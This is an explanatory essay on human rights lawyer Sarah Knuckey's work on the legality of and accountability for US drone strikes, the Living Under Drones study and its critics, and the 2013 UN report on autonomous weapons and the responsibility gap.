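# Sarah Knuckey on accountability for drone strikes and autonomous weapons

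## Sarah Knuckey's career and the legal argument on targeted killing

Sarah Knuckey is an Australian human rights lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School in New York. She directs its Human Rights Clinic, where students investigate abuses together with the people who suffered them. She studied law at the University of Western Australia, clerked for Michael Kirby, a judge of Australia's High Court, and then studied law at Harvard. She directed the Project on Extrajudicial Executions at New York University (NYU) before moving to Columbia in July 2014. Part of her work, beginning in about 2012, concerns US drone strikes in Pakistan and, later, weapons that could pick their own targets.

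For much of that time she also advised the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, the independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on unlawful killings. Philip Alston held the post from 2004 to 2010, and Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, succeeded him. Her biographies give different dates for her advisory role. The author's note to a January 2013 article lists her as a former adviser, 2007 to 2011, while *Sarah Knuckey*, a profile on Just Security, the legal website she helped to found, gives 2007 to 2016. Columbia Law School's *International Human Rights Lawyer Sarah Knuckey to Join Law School Faculty* (February 2014) describes her as the Rapporteur's current special adviser, so she probably served twice, with a gap that the longer range does not show.

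More recently, she chaired the legal working group for the redrafting of the Minnesota Protocol, international guidelines for investigating suspicious deaths, and she has published a good deal on trauma and burnout among human rights workers. In *Decolonial Human Rights Practice*, Knuckey, Parrin and Reddy (2026) examine how human rights organisations try to dismantle a system that has long favoured groups from the Global North over those in the Global South.

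The January 2013 article she wrote with Heyns sets out the legal argument behind her work on drones. Heyns held the UN post at the time, but they wrote in a personal capacity, so the article is not a UN document.

A targeted killing is the premeditated killing by a state of a particular person who is not in its custody. Armed drones, which have made such killings easier, are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons. People control them remotely and decide when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

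Human rights law sets out what states owe to individuals. Outside armed conflict, it allows intentional lethal force only where necessary against an imminent threat to life. Humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, is more permissive. It governs whom the parties may attack and how much harm to civilians they may cause. Accountability here means the duty to investigate a killing, establish who is responsible and provide redress if it was unlawful. Lawyers speak of an accountability gap when a killing is unlawful but no person or body can properly bear responsibility for it. Transparency means disclosing the facts, legal reasons and procedures that outsiders need to judge whether force is lawful.

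### The tests for a lawful strike

By the end of 2012, the United States had carried out an estimated 52 drone strikes in Pakistan under President Bush and 301 under President Obama, with at least 40 more reported in Yemen. In *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices*, Heyns and Knuckey (2013) write that international law has no blanket ban on targeted killing and that essentially the same rules apply to a drone operator and a sniper. They object that some governments were stretching those rules, or offering only general assurances that they had followed them.

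A strike abroad first needs a justification towards the state on whose territory it lands, because the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. That state may consent. Otherwise, the attacker must be acting in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council. Heyns, Akande and colleagues, in *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, a longer study in which Knuckey had no part, explain that only a state's highest authorities can give consent, not a regional government or a single agency. Pakistan consented to US strikes and later withdrew its consent. Yemen and Somalia did not withdraw theirs, but their governments' hold on power was weak enough to put its validity in question.

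Heyns and Knuckey read the right of self-defence narrowly. A state may use force only in response to a sufficiently grave armed attack, and that force must be directly linked to the attack. The attack must generally have already happened, though they accept that a state may also act against one that is truly imminent.

The next question is whether an armed conflict exists. That depends on the facts, and a government cannot create a conflict by announcing that it is at war. If there is no armed conflict, human rights law applies strictly, and a killing is lawful only if it was necessary to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. Heyns and Knuckey cite a November 2012 news report in which the family and neighbours of a Yemeni man killed by a US drone wondered why nobody had taken him alive, which is the right question to ask under human rights law.

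Even in an armed conflict, the target must be lawful. In a war between a state and an armed group, a lawful target is a person who directly participates in hostilities or, under the approach of the International Committee of the Red Cross, someone with a continuous combat function in the group. Heyns and Knuckey therefore object to the word "militant", which is common in news reports of strikes but has no legal meaning and hides whether the person killed was a lawful target. The attacker must also direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians as such (distinction), avoid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and take feasible steps to check the target and spare bystanders (precaution).

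A strike that passes the territorial test may still be illegal on other grounds, because the obligations are owed to different parties. The ban on force across borders protects the host state's sovereignty, and that state can waive it. The right to life belongs to each person the strike might kill, and no government can waive it for them. Heyns and Knuckey add that the host state has its own duty to protect the lives of people on its territory. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, states in its commentary on state responsibility that self-defence does not excuse breaches of humanitarian law or of human rights that allow no exception. Conversely, Heyns and colleagues point out that a strike that kills only a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker had no right to use force in that country.

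### An illustration

In a hypothetical strike, a State A drone kills a man and his driver in a car on a country road in State B. The man belonged to an armed group that once bombed State A's embassy.

If State B's president agreed to the strike beforehand, State A has not violated State B's sovereignty. If only a provincial governor agreed, State A would have to show that the embassy bombing was grave enough to count as an armed attack and that this killing was directly linked to it, or that the man was about to attack again.

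Suppose next that the bombing was the group's only attack and that no fighting has followed. There is then no armed conflict, even if State A's leaders call it a war, so human rights law governs. The man was driving to a wedding, was not threatening anyone's life at that moment, and the police could have arrested him at a checkpoint ten kilometres ahead. The killing was therefore unlawful, regardless of what State B's president had agreed to. The conclusion would be different if he had been minutes from a crowded market with a bomb in the car and only a missile could have stopped him.

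Suppose instead that State A's forces and the group have been fighting pitched battles for months. If the man commanded fighters, State A could attack him on the way to the wedding without showing that he was an imminent threat to anyone, but it could not do so if he only wrote the group's pamphlets. Even if he was a commander, and assuming his driver was a civilian, State A would have to weigh the driver's likely death against the military value of killing the commander, confirm that it had the right man, and wait for him to be alone if feasible.

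Killing the commander is therefore plainly unlawful in the first version but may be lawful in the second. The only difference is that the second takes place during an armed conflict, which is why the US government made its claim to be in one central to its case.

### The US government's case and the reply

The Obama administration made that case mostly in speeches, which Zenko collected in *How the Obama Administration Justifies Targeted Killings*. In *The Obama Administration and International Law*, Koh (2010), the State Department's Legal Adviser, argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces" because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that it also had a right to defend itself. He said that members of such groups are belligerents, and that a state at war owes enemy belligerents no legal process before it attacks them. His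 precedent came from the Second World War, when American airmen tracked and shot down the aircraft carrying the Japanese admiral who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. He added that targeting individuals limits the violence and spares civilians.

John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, extended the argument beyond Afghanistan in a Harvard speech in September 2011. He said that because the conflict was with al-Qaeda and not with a country, the United States could act against the group elsewhere without "a separate self-defense analysis each time". Holder (2012), in *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at Northwestern University School of Law*, limited this to cases where the host state consented or was unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The argument has force because an enemy that plans attacks from several countries would otherwise gain legal shelter by crossing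 a border into a place where nobody can or will arrest it.

Brennan acknowledged that some close allies would accept strikes outside the main war zones only against imminent threats. He thought this differed little from US practice, since the United States was going after people who did threaten it, and that the real issue was how to define "imminent". Al-Qaeda does not wear uniforms or mass troops at a border, and it can kill many people with little warning, so a government that waits for visible preparations may act too late. Holder turned this into a standard under which officials should consider the window of opportunity to act, the harm to civilians if they miss it, and the chance of preventing future disasters. Under this standard, they need not wait for "some theoretical end-stage of planning".

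In *Holder on Targeted Strikes*, a commentary on the speech, law professor Chesney (2012) described this as a "last window of opportunity" model that replaces strict closeness in time. But Holder offered it, along with a requirement that capture not be feasible, as part of a constitutional test for killing US citizens. He did not extend those conditions to foreigners.

Heyns and Knuckey partly agree. They also reject the distinction between "hot" and "cold" battlefields, since a killing is either part of an armed conflict or not. But they call the category of associated forces ill-defined, and they say the government had offered "little to no evidence" that everyone it killed was directly participating in hostilities or had a continuous combat function. They were also troubled by anonymous officials' statements to the *New York Times* that the government generally counted adult men killed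 in a strike zone as combatants. They find it hard to see how most killings in 2012 could be self-defence against an attack in 2001, especially as the strikes spread to groups with weak ties to the original attackers. They also argue that when someone has been on a kill list for a long time, it is hard to believe that an attack by that person is imminent.

The point about lists is strong if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning. It is weaker under Holder's definition, because a suspect can be on a list for a year but within reach for only ten minutes. Holder's standard has a worse problem, though, because a man whose plot is years from completion could meet it if the United States were about to lose its chance to kill him.

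The dispute over imminence matters less if the armed conflict is real, because humanitarian law does not require a fighter to be an imminent threat before the other side attacks. Much of the legal argument therefore depends on whether the conflict with al-Qaeda extended to the places and groups the United States was striking. Heyns and Knuckey discuss this only briefly and do not prove that it did not. They usually write that it is "far from clear" that a requirement was met, and they blame the government for the lack of clarity. Journalists had also reported second strikes on people who came to help the victims of a first. Heyns and Knuckey state categorically that these strikes were war crimes if the United States was deliberately targeting civilian rescuers in an armed conflict.

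### Accountability as a duty, and the danger of precedent

Because their argument depends so much on missing evidence, Heyns and Knuckey demand that evidence. They hold that accountability for unlawful killings is a legal duty in both war and peace. The duty falls first on the national legal system. If that fails, other states and the UN have a legitimate concern in the matter, as they do with killings in Syria or Sri Lanka. The United States had not always accepted this outside scrutiny. Asma Jahangir, Alston's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, concluded in 2003 that a US strike in Yemen the year before was a clear extrajudicial execution. When Alston later asked about another strike, the US government replied that neither the Special Rapporteur nor the Human Rights Council had any mandate over killings in armed conflict, a position Heyns and Knuckey call untenable.

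They want governments to disclose the legal basis for their targeted killings and enough facts to test it: who has died, whether civilians were among them, on what factual grounds the state targeted them, and what procedures exist to keep strikes lawful. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell a lawful strike from an unlawful one, and nobody can compensate the families of people wrongly killed. Leaks to reporters cannot replace official statements and formal cooperation with investigators. By then, Knuckey had co-authored *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report based partly on interviews with witnesses and survivors.

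Heyns and Knuckey also worry that other states will imitate the United States. By 2012, some 76 countries had uncrewed aircraft of some kind, up from 42 in 2005, and several were developing armed ones. If one government may kill abroad whenever it perceives a danger that might materialise some day, and need not explain itself, there is no principled basis for denying others the same freedom. The US government did not dispute this risk. In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, the speech in which he publicly acknowledged the drone strikes, Brennan (2012) said that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow", and that not all of those nations would put the same value on human life. To address this, he said the United States should hold itself to high standards and careful internal review. But another state could copy the secrecy without the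 care, and foreign governments would be no more able to check its assurances than they were to check Brennan's. Heyns and Knuckey wanted states to act earlier on autonomous weapons than they had on drones, and to confront the dangers before anyone used the weapons.

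## The investigation of US drone strikes in Pakistan and the demand for disclosure

Shortly before Knuckey and Heyns asked the US government to disclose whom it was killing, Knuckey had tried to find out without its help. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a study by law clinics at Stanford and NYU, examines what American drones had done to people in North Waziristan, part of Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas. Knuckey led the NYU team, and James Cavallaro and Stephan Sonnenberg led Stanford's. The three directed the work and edited the final text, while students drafted the initial sections. Stanford started alone in December 2011, and the NYU team, including Knuckey, joined for the second of two research trips to Pakistan.

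### How the researchers worked

The idea came from Reprieve, a British charity that campaigns against the strikes. It asked the Stanford clinic to investigate independently whether the strikes were legal and whether they harmed civilians. Over nine months, the researchers interviewed more than 130 people. Sixty-nine of them had survived or witnessed a strike, lived under drone surveillance, or lost relatives in North Waziristan. The rest included officials, politicians, doctors, aid workers and journalists.

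The researchers never went to Waziristan because it was dangerous and the Pakistani military kept out foreigners and even Pakistanis from other regions. The witnesses traveled to meet them in Islamabad, Peshawar and other cities, on journeys that took between eight hours and several days and passed through dozens of checkpoints.

Most of the 69 interviewees came through the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a legal non-profit in Islamabad that represents drone victims and is Reprieve's partner in Pakistan. Nine were its clients. The two organisations arranged and paid for most of the victims' travel, and one of their researchers sat in on some interviews. Nobody was paid for taking part. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours and included a translator and at least one researcher from the clinics. Those who made the journey were all men, partly because local custom separates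 men and women. The team therefore learned about women's lives mostly from husbands, fathers, sons and health workers.

The team checked the accounts against one another, press reports and other investigations. Many witnesses brought victims' identity cards, and some brought photographs or medical records. The researchers also examined missile fragments. In July 2012, they asked the US National Security Council for a meeting, but had received no answer by the time they published.

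### The strike at Datta Khel

They reconstructed three strikes in detail. The deadliest was on 17 March 2011 in the town of Datta Khel, where about 40 men had gathered at an open-air bus depot to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. They were holding a jirga, the council through which communities in the area make decisions. The men included 35 government-appointed tribal leaders and several members of a government-paid local police force. Four men from a local Taliban group reportedly came too, because the dispute could not be resolved without them. A Pakistani brigadier said the leaders had told the local military post about the meeting ten days in advance.

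The men sat in two circles, a few metres apart. At about 10:45 in the morning, a missile hit one of the circles. Ahmed Jan, who was sitting in it, remembered hearing a hiss and then being thrown through the air. Everyone else in his circle died. At least one more missile hit the second circle. The strikes killed at least 42 people and injured 14. Khalil Khan, whose father was among the dead, ran to the depot from the bazaar and could only collect pieces of flesh for a coffin. Most of the dead had supported large households on government allowances that their sons could not inherit.

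Pakistani security officials first described the target as a house where Taliban fighters were meeting, but Pakistan's army chief then condemned the killing of "peaceful citizens". US officials, speaking anonymously, continued to insist that all the dead were insurgents, and one said that they had behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda. But even if the four Taliban members were lawful targets, their presence would not have made the elders around them lawful targets. The Associated Press investigated separately and also concluded that civilians had died. In 2014, the UN expert on counterterrorism and human rights, Ben Emmerson, listed the strike among cases that needed prompt investigation (Common Dreams, 2014).

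Knuckey helped direct and edit this account, but she probably did not hear the testimony herself, because the Datta Khel interviews that the clinics cite date from February 2012, before the NYU team's trip.

### Life between the strikes

The study's more original part concerns people who had not been hit by a missile. Witnesses described drones circling day and night, and a constant fear that one might fire. A man who had lost both legs in a strike said that people were afraid whenever they sat down together. Some avoided jirgas and funerals. Parents kept children at home, and some children injured or traumatised by strikes dropped out of school. Medical experts at Stanford reviewed the passages on psychological harm but had not examined the witnesses.

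Neighbours and aid workers had become afraid to help the wounded because of the second strikes on rescuers. If that fear was widespread, some people probably died of injuries they could have survived with help, and a count of people killed by missiles would not show that lack of help contributed to their deaths.

Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law recommended that the United States fundamentally re-evaluate its drone strikes in Pakistan. They asked the government to publish the Justice Department's legal memoranda and the criteria for "signature strikes", in which operators choose targets by their behaviour without knowing who they are. They also called for independent investigations, compensation for civilians and an end to second strikes as rescuers arrive. They asked journalists to stop writing "militant" without explaining where the label came from.

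### Counting the dead

The clinics took their totals from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London that compiled press reports of strikes and checked some of them in Pakistan. A slightly later version of its count, which Heyns and Knuckey used in their article, gives 472–885 civilians among 2,593–3,387 dead. Even if one accepts the full count, the civilian share could be anywhere from about 14% (472 / 3,387) to about 34% (885 / 2,593).

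The press reports on which such counts were based often disagreed. After a strike on 24 May 2012, the AP reported ten dead in a "militant hideout", most of them Uzbeks. Agence France-Presse reported five dead, while the BBC reported at least eight dead in a house, of Turkmen origin. Within a day, other outlets reported that the missiles had hit a mosque during morning prayers. Reporters could rarely visit, so they relied on anonymous officials or on local correspondents, who faced threats from both the Taliban and the Pakistani military.

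Counts of civilian deaths could be too high or too low. The Taliban had a reason to exaggerate them. But neighbours often did not know how many women and children lived behind a family's walls, and in the early years Pakistan had passed off some American strikes as its own operations or as accidents.

Official US figures were far lower, partly because the US reportedly counted adult men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This rule had troubled Heyns and Knuckey. If a missile killed two fighters, six male farmers, a woman and a child, eight of the ten dead would be civilians, but an official following the rule would record two civilian deaths.

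The rule could greatly reduce the civilian count. *Living Under Drones* reported 2,562–3,325 deaths, including 474–881 civilians, of whom 176 were children. If all the adult civilians were men whom nobody later cleared, only the children would still count as civilians, and the civilian share would fall to between 5% and 7%. The real fall would be smaller, since some of the adults were women. At Datta Khel, where all the known attendees were men, the rule could reduce the civilian toll to zero. In June 2011, Brennan claimed that the United States had not killed a single civilian since the previous August, a period that includes the Datta Khel strike.

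Clearing a dead man's name was also difficult. Missiles burned many bodies beyond recognition, and the researchers found little evidence that US officials visited the sites. Officials told the *New York Times* that they watched the aftermath on video, tracked funerals and intercepted calls and emails, but most households in the area had no internet connection.

### Criticism of the study

Christine Fair, a professor at Georgetown University, attacked the study's methods in Good Authority's *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* (2014). She saw a conflict of interest, since an organisation that opposed the strikes had proposed the research and its partner had found most of the witnesses. She argued that witnesses who depended on campaigners for the journey home might tell them what they wanted to hear. The clinics answer that they designed the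 project, analysed the evidence and wrote the text independently. They had also disclosed who paid for the travel. But disclosure does not remove the pressure on a witness, and it would have been better if nobody from Reprieve or the Foundation had been in the room.

Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer at Reprieve, replied to Fair in Good Authority a week later. Someone of the same name was among the Stanford students who drafted the study, so she was probably defending work she had helped write.

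Fair also objected that the researchers had picked unusually deadly strikes and had spoken to people who came forward as victims. She preferred the AP's inquiry, in which local reporters interviewed about 80 villagers at the sites of ten strikes. They found that about 70% of the dead were combatants, or nearly 90% excluding the Datta Khel strike. Gibson replied that the AP had confirmed the study's account of Datta Khel and that the AP's overall result was close to the Bureau's. She conceded that the study's strikes might be atypical, but said nobody outside the government could know.

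Both have a point. A sample like the clinics' can show that a particular strike killed particular people, especially when others confirm it independently, but not how often strikes killed civilians or how many people in Waziristan lived in fear. The AP's ten strikes were not typical either, since it had chosen the ones with the highest reported death tolls. A single strike can raise the civilian share in a sample of ten from about 10% to 30%, so no small sample is a safe guide to the whole campaign.

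According to Fair, the physical evidence was weaker than it looked. Nobody could trace the missile fragments from the strike site to the interview room. Pakistan's air force had also flown more than 5,500 strike sorties over two years, compared with 379 American drone strikes in a decade, so a grieving family might blame the wrong aircraft. This is a serious problem for poorly documented incidents, but not for Datta Khel, where US officials disputed who had died but did not dispute that the strike was American.

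She argued that the researchers blamed drones for trauma that the Taliban and the Pakistani army had also caused, and that drones usually fly too high to hear. Gibson answered the second point by citing David Rohde, a *New York Times* reporter held captive for months in the tribal areas, who described the buzz as a constant reminder of imminent death. The first point is harder to answer, because interviews alone could not separate one source of fear from another. The clinics did acknowledge the harm done by the Taliban, and said they were filling a gap in what others had documented.

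Fair wrote that many people in the tribal areas supported the strikes because the alternatives, Taliban rule or Pakistani bombardment, were worse. Gibson countered with a 2014 Pew poll in which only 3% of Pakistanis supported the strikes. But most Pakistanis live far from Waziristan, so a national poll does not show what people there thought.

The claim that strikes helped militants recruit is even weaker. In their summary, Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law support it with a line from the *New York Times* calling drones the militants' "recruiting tool of choice" and a poll in which 74% of Pakistanis considered the United States an enemy. Anger at the United States is not evidence that anyone enlisted. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare recruitment in places with and without strikes, or ask recruits why they joined.

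Finally, Fair called every database of strikes flawed because all of them depended on contradictory news reports. The clinics had said much the same. They preferred the Bureau because it gave ranges, updated its entries and linked to 344 sources for 27 strikes in 2012, whereas the New America Foundation, a think tank, linked to 107 for the same strikes. The Bureau's count is therefore the best of the flawed databases, but it would also contain any error that every newspaper copied from the same official.

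### The Columbia clinic's reports

Knuckey continued this work at Columbia and wrote for Just Security, where an older profile lists drones among her specialities. The drone reports that the Columbia clinic published before she arrived in 2014, including *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (2012), are not her work.

The clinic's next major report on the subject was *Out of the Shadows*, whose lead authors were Moorehead, Hussein and Alhariri (2017). According to its acknowledgements, Knuckey initiated the project, helped to supervise it and contributed research and comments. *Out of the Shadows* measured the US government's secrecy by grading it on a five-point scale for what it had disclosed about its rules, strikes, decision-making and investigations. Of 721 reported strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between 2002 and May 2017, the government had specifically acknowledged about 153, or roughly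 a fifth, most of them since 2014.

The government had also published totals for strikes outside active war zones from 2009 to 2016. It put civilian deaths below 120, while the lowest count by independent organisations was almost 400. A bereaved family cannot tell from such totals whether their son was counted, or whether he was counted as a civilian or a combatant. Moorehead told The Intercept, in *U.S. Has Only Acknowledged A Fifth of Its Lethal Strikes* (2017), that only two civilians, both Westerners, had received formal acknowledgement, an apology and compensation.

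Moorehead and colleagues accept that governments must keep some secrets, for example to protect informants. But they argue that the United States had withheld much that it could safely have released, and that its own later disclosures proved this.

*In Search of Answers* (2020), a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia's Human Rights Institute, examined how well the military investigated itself. The team analysed 228 military investigations into reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015 and interviewed current and former officers. Knuckey has co-directed the institute, but that does not make her an author of the study. Her colleague Priyanka Motaparthy was a co-author.

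Investigators inspected the site in only 16% of the cases, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation (2024) reported that they interviewed military witnesses but almost entirely ignored survivors and relatives. Visiting a site in a war zone may be too dangerous, but that does not explain why investigators so rarely sought civilian witnesses by other means. These omissions also affect the military's public casualty figures, which are based on its own assessments.

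### What the United States disclosed and withdrew

The US government became less secretive under Obama, partly because of lawsuits. Obama formally admitted in 2013 that strikes had killed civilians. In 2016, his administration released its rules for strikes outside active war zones, which stated a preference for capture over killing and required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. It also published its first casualty totals, but did not break them down by country or year, so outsiders could not check them. By then, it usually announced strikes in Somalia and Yemen but still acknowledged almost none in Pakistan.

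Most of this was presidential policy, which the next president could undo. Trump adopted weaker rules in his first term, and in March 2019 he revoked the part of a 2016 executive order that required a yearly public count of strikes and deaths outside war zones, including those by the CIA. The Columbia clinic then joined other groups in a letter, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), asking Congress to require reporting by statute.

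A statute already required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from military operations. Under Knuckey's direction, the clinic tested how the Pentagon handled outside evidence. With Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, it submitted 12 reports of civilian harm in Yemen, and the Pentagon noted 11 of them in its next annual report, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). Later that year, The Intercept (2021) reported that the two groups were asking the defence secretary for new investigations, an apology for the deaths the military had already admitted, and compensation. Congress had authorised $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020 and one in 2021.

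US officials defended the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 as "righteous" but, after independent scrutiny, admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. CIVIC (2022) told the Senate that the Air Force's inspector general had partly blamed confirmation bias, and that a military study had identified much the same problem eight years earlier.

In 2022, Biden adopted new rules that required the president's approval for strikes outside conventional war zones and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration released part of them the next year (Kokotakis, 2023). Also in 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm (DoD Inspector General, 2026).

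On 30 January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's rules and restored those of his own first term, which governed US strikes for the rest of the year, according to the White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026). Commanders could strike members of designated terrorist groups without White House approval, an official told Air Force Times (2025). The administration also ended the civilian harm programme, as Allam (2026) describes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The Pentagon cut civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The defence secretary had overruled senior officers who wanted to keep the programme, but he may have to restore part of it, according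 to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

The annual report continued because the law required it. In August 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, acknowledged that its operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It had acknowledged two deaths for 2024. All the casualties recorded for 2025 came from three strikes in Yemen that April, and the military was still assessing 15 other incidents there in February 2026, according to Singh and Ali (2026). One of the three strikes, on the port of Ras Issa, killed 80 civilians.

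This is a substantial admission, and it supports the clinic's case for putting disclosure into law. But the total excludes everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) noted. The total also covers only military operations, whereas the CIA ran the drone campaign in Pakistan. CIVIC told the Senate that civilians harmed in the agency's covert strikes "virtually never" receive an investigation, an acknowledgement or amends.

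## The 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics and the accountability gap

In October 2012, a month after she and her colleagues published *Living Under Drones*, Knuckey hosted a meeting of experts to help Heyns with his next annual report to the UN Human Rights Council, which was about weapons that would kill without a person deciding to fire. Two NYU bodies, the Global Justice Clinic and the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, hosted the meeting with her and helped prepare background materials. Heyns (2013) thanks all three in the first footnote of *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and separately thanks four other people for help with the writing. The report's conclusions are his, and the footnote is not evidence that Knuckey shared them.

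Knuckey had already spoken about international law and lethal autonomous robotics in April 2012, at a drone summit in Washington that Reprieve organised with two American activist groups. According to a note in her article with Heyns, she said that the ethical and legal concerns needed attention before anyone deployed the technology. The article ends with the same appeal.

Alston had raised the matter at the UN even earlier, in a 2010 report to the General Assembly. He called for "urgent consideration" of the legal, ethical and moral implications of robotic weapons, and for a group of experts to examine whether such weapons could comply with international law. Knuckey was one of his advisers then, but that report was not hers either.

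Heyns thought autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some situations. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. It might comply on a traditional battlefield, he thought, but fail when it had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He doubted that a human supervisor would help much, because a robot may decide too quickly for anyone to overrule it. He also asked whether it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, however well it performs. He treated accountability as a separate question, which arises after a machine has killed someone unlawfully.

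### Who answers for the killing

Suppose an army sends an armed robot to patrol a village that rebels left a week ago. A plumber is walking to his van with a length of pipe on his shoulder. The robot's software classifies the pipe as a rocket launcher, and the robot shoots him dead. Any attentive soldier would have seen the van and the tools and held fire. Suppose also that the killing is unlawful, although nobody wanted the plumber dead.

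Punishing the robot would make no sense, since it has no moral agency. The programmer wrote the recognition software years earlier and has never heard of the village. Prosecutors could charge him if he had designed the robot to kill civilians, but here there was at most a mistake, and it may have been someone else's. Heyns points out that a vast number of people help to build such a weapon, and that probably none of them understands how all its parts interact.

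The plumber's widow might sue the manufacturer under something like strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Heyns notes that these laws remain largely untested on robots, and he questions whether it is fair to leave the burden of suing to victims, who would often have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes a further obstacle in the United States, where military contractors generally escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Contractors also owe no duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force.

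The commander seems a better candidate for liability, because commanders can already be held responsible for crimes by soldiers who make their own decisions. This responsibility applies only if the commander knew or should have known that a subordinate was going to commit a crime, or had committed one, and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns asks whether a commander would understand the robot's programming well enough to deserve a conviction. The difficulty is greatest with machines that learn, which can behave in ways that the people who program or deploy them cannot foresee (Heyns 2017).

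Heyns also lists the subordinate who deploys the weapon and the political leader, but does not examine either separately. In this case, the soldier who switched the robot on was obeying an order to start a patrol, and did not choose when it fired or at whom. The defence minister who approved the robots knew even less about that street. Either might be guilty if they had known that the robots shot at people carrying tools, but neither did.

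That leaves the state, which Heyns does not list as a candidate. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone, so it could owe the widow compensation. But it might deny that its robot fired, call the plumber a militant, or keep the evidence secret. Even if it paid, no individual would be punished.

Heyns writes that if every candidate for responsibility proves inappropriate or impractical, there will be a "responsibility vacuum" and impunity for all use of these weapons. He thinks this also matters for future victims, because people who expect to be held responsible for a death have a reason to prevent it. He concludes that a weapon should be considered unethical and unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

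The moral case for this is stronger than the legal one. Existing treaties ban weapons mainly for striking indiscriminately or causing unnecessary suffering. Heyns cites two works on robot ethics, not a treaty, for his new ground. He also makes the conclusion conditional, then suggests how states might keep somebody responsible.

### Closing the gap

One suggestion is to assign responsibility in advance, so that a named officer would answer for the plumber's death. It would be fair to make her check that engineers had tested the robot in villages like this one, and to punish her if she did not, but not to imprison her for something she could not have foreseen.

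Another option is to fit the robots with recorders and require a review of the footage after every killing, whether the person killed was a civilian or a combatant. A review limited to civilian deaths would miss the plumber if the army had recorded him as a combatant. The footage could also show what the robot's sensors had detected, which may be more reliable than a soldier's memory. But it helps outsiders only if the government releases it. US officials watched video after drone strikes, but families in Waziristan could not use it to challenge the official account.

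Heyns also mentions splitting responsibility among the candidates. This could work for damages, with the manufacturer and the army each paying a share, but a court cannot divide a criminal conviction into shares. States could also amend the rules on command responsibility or rely more on state responsibility, though state responsibility would not help when an armed group used the weapon.

A government could reply that there is no accountability gap, since commanders and states already answer for the weapons they use. When the Human Rights Council debated the report in May 2013, Britain said that existing international law was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. Switzerland was more worried about the technology, but it too said that states may never delegate their responsibility for lethal force. In 2019, the parties to the CCW agreed on the principle that such weapons should operate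 "within a responsible chain of human command and control" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025).

This reply works if the commander was at fault. If trials had shown that the robot mistook tools for weapons and he sent it to the village anyway, investigators could charge him, though perhaps not with a war crime, since crimes such as attacking civilians generally require intent or knowledge. But if the robot had passed thousands of realistic trials and engineers still could not work out why it fired, the commander would have done nothing wrong. A court should not convict him just because the widow deserves an answer.

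Human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison, so an unpunished death does not prove that robots create a new problem. But investigators could ask a soldier what he saw, and a court could convict him if he knew the plumber was harmless. When a robot fires the same shot, there may be no one with a guilty mind. The gap is therefore real but narrower than Heyns's phrase about impunity for all use suggests. It is widest when careful people use an unpredictable machine, and it affects punishment more than compensation.

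Compensation depends on a state's willingness to admit what it has done. The Pentagon made almost no payments to civilian victims in 2020 and 2021, although Congress had authorised the money. This failure occurred even though people decided on every US drone strike, so keeping a human chain of command would not fix it.

### Human rights law beyond the battlefield

The plumber's case would be different if the police had sent the robot and there were no war. Heyns expected autonomous weapons to be used in such settings. Drones had spread easily beyond recognised battlefields, and he thought states would want autonomous weapons for targeted killing and might turn them on protesters at home, since robots do not question orders. Heyns and Knuckey had already warned about armed police drones, citing a Texas sheriff's office that had considered arming its drone with rubber bullets and tear gas.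 According to the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, Heyns later said he might have underestimated how soon highly autonomous weapons would reach law enforcement.

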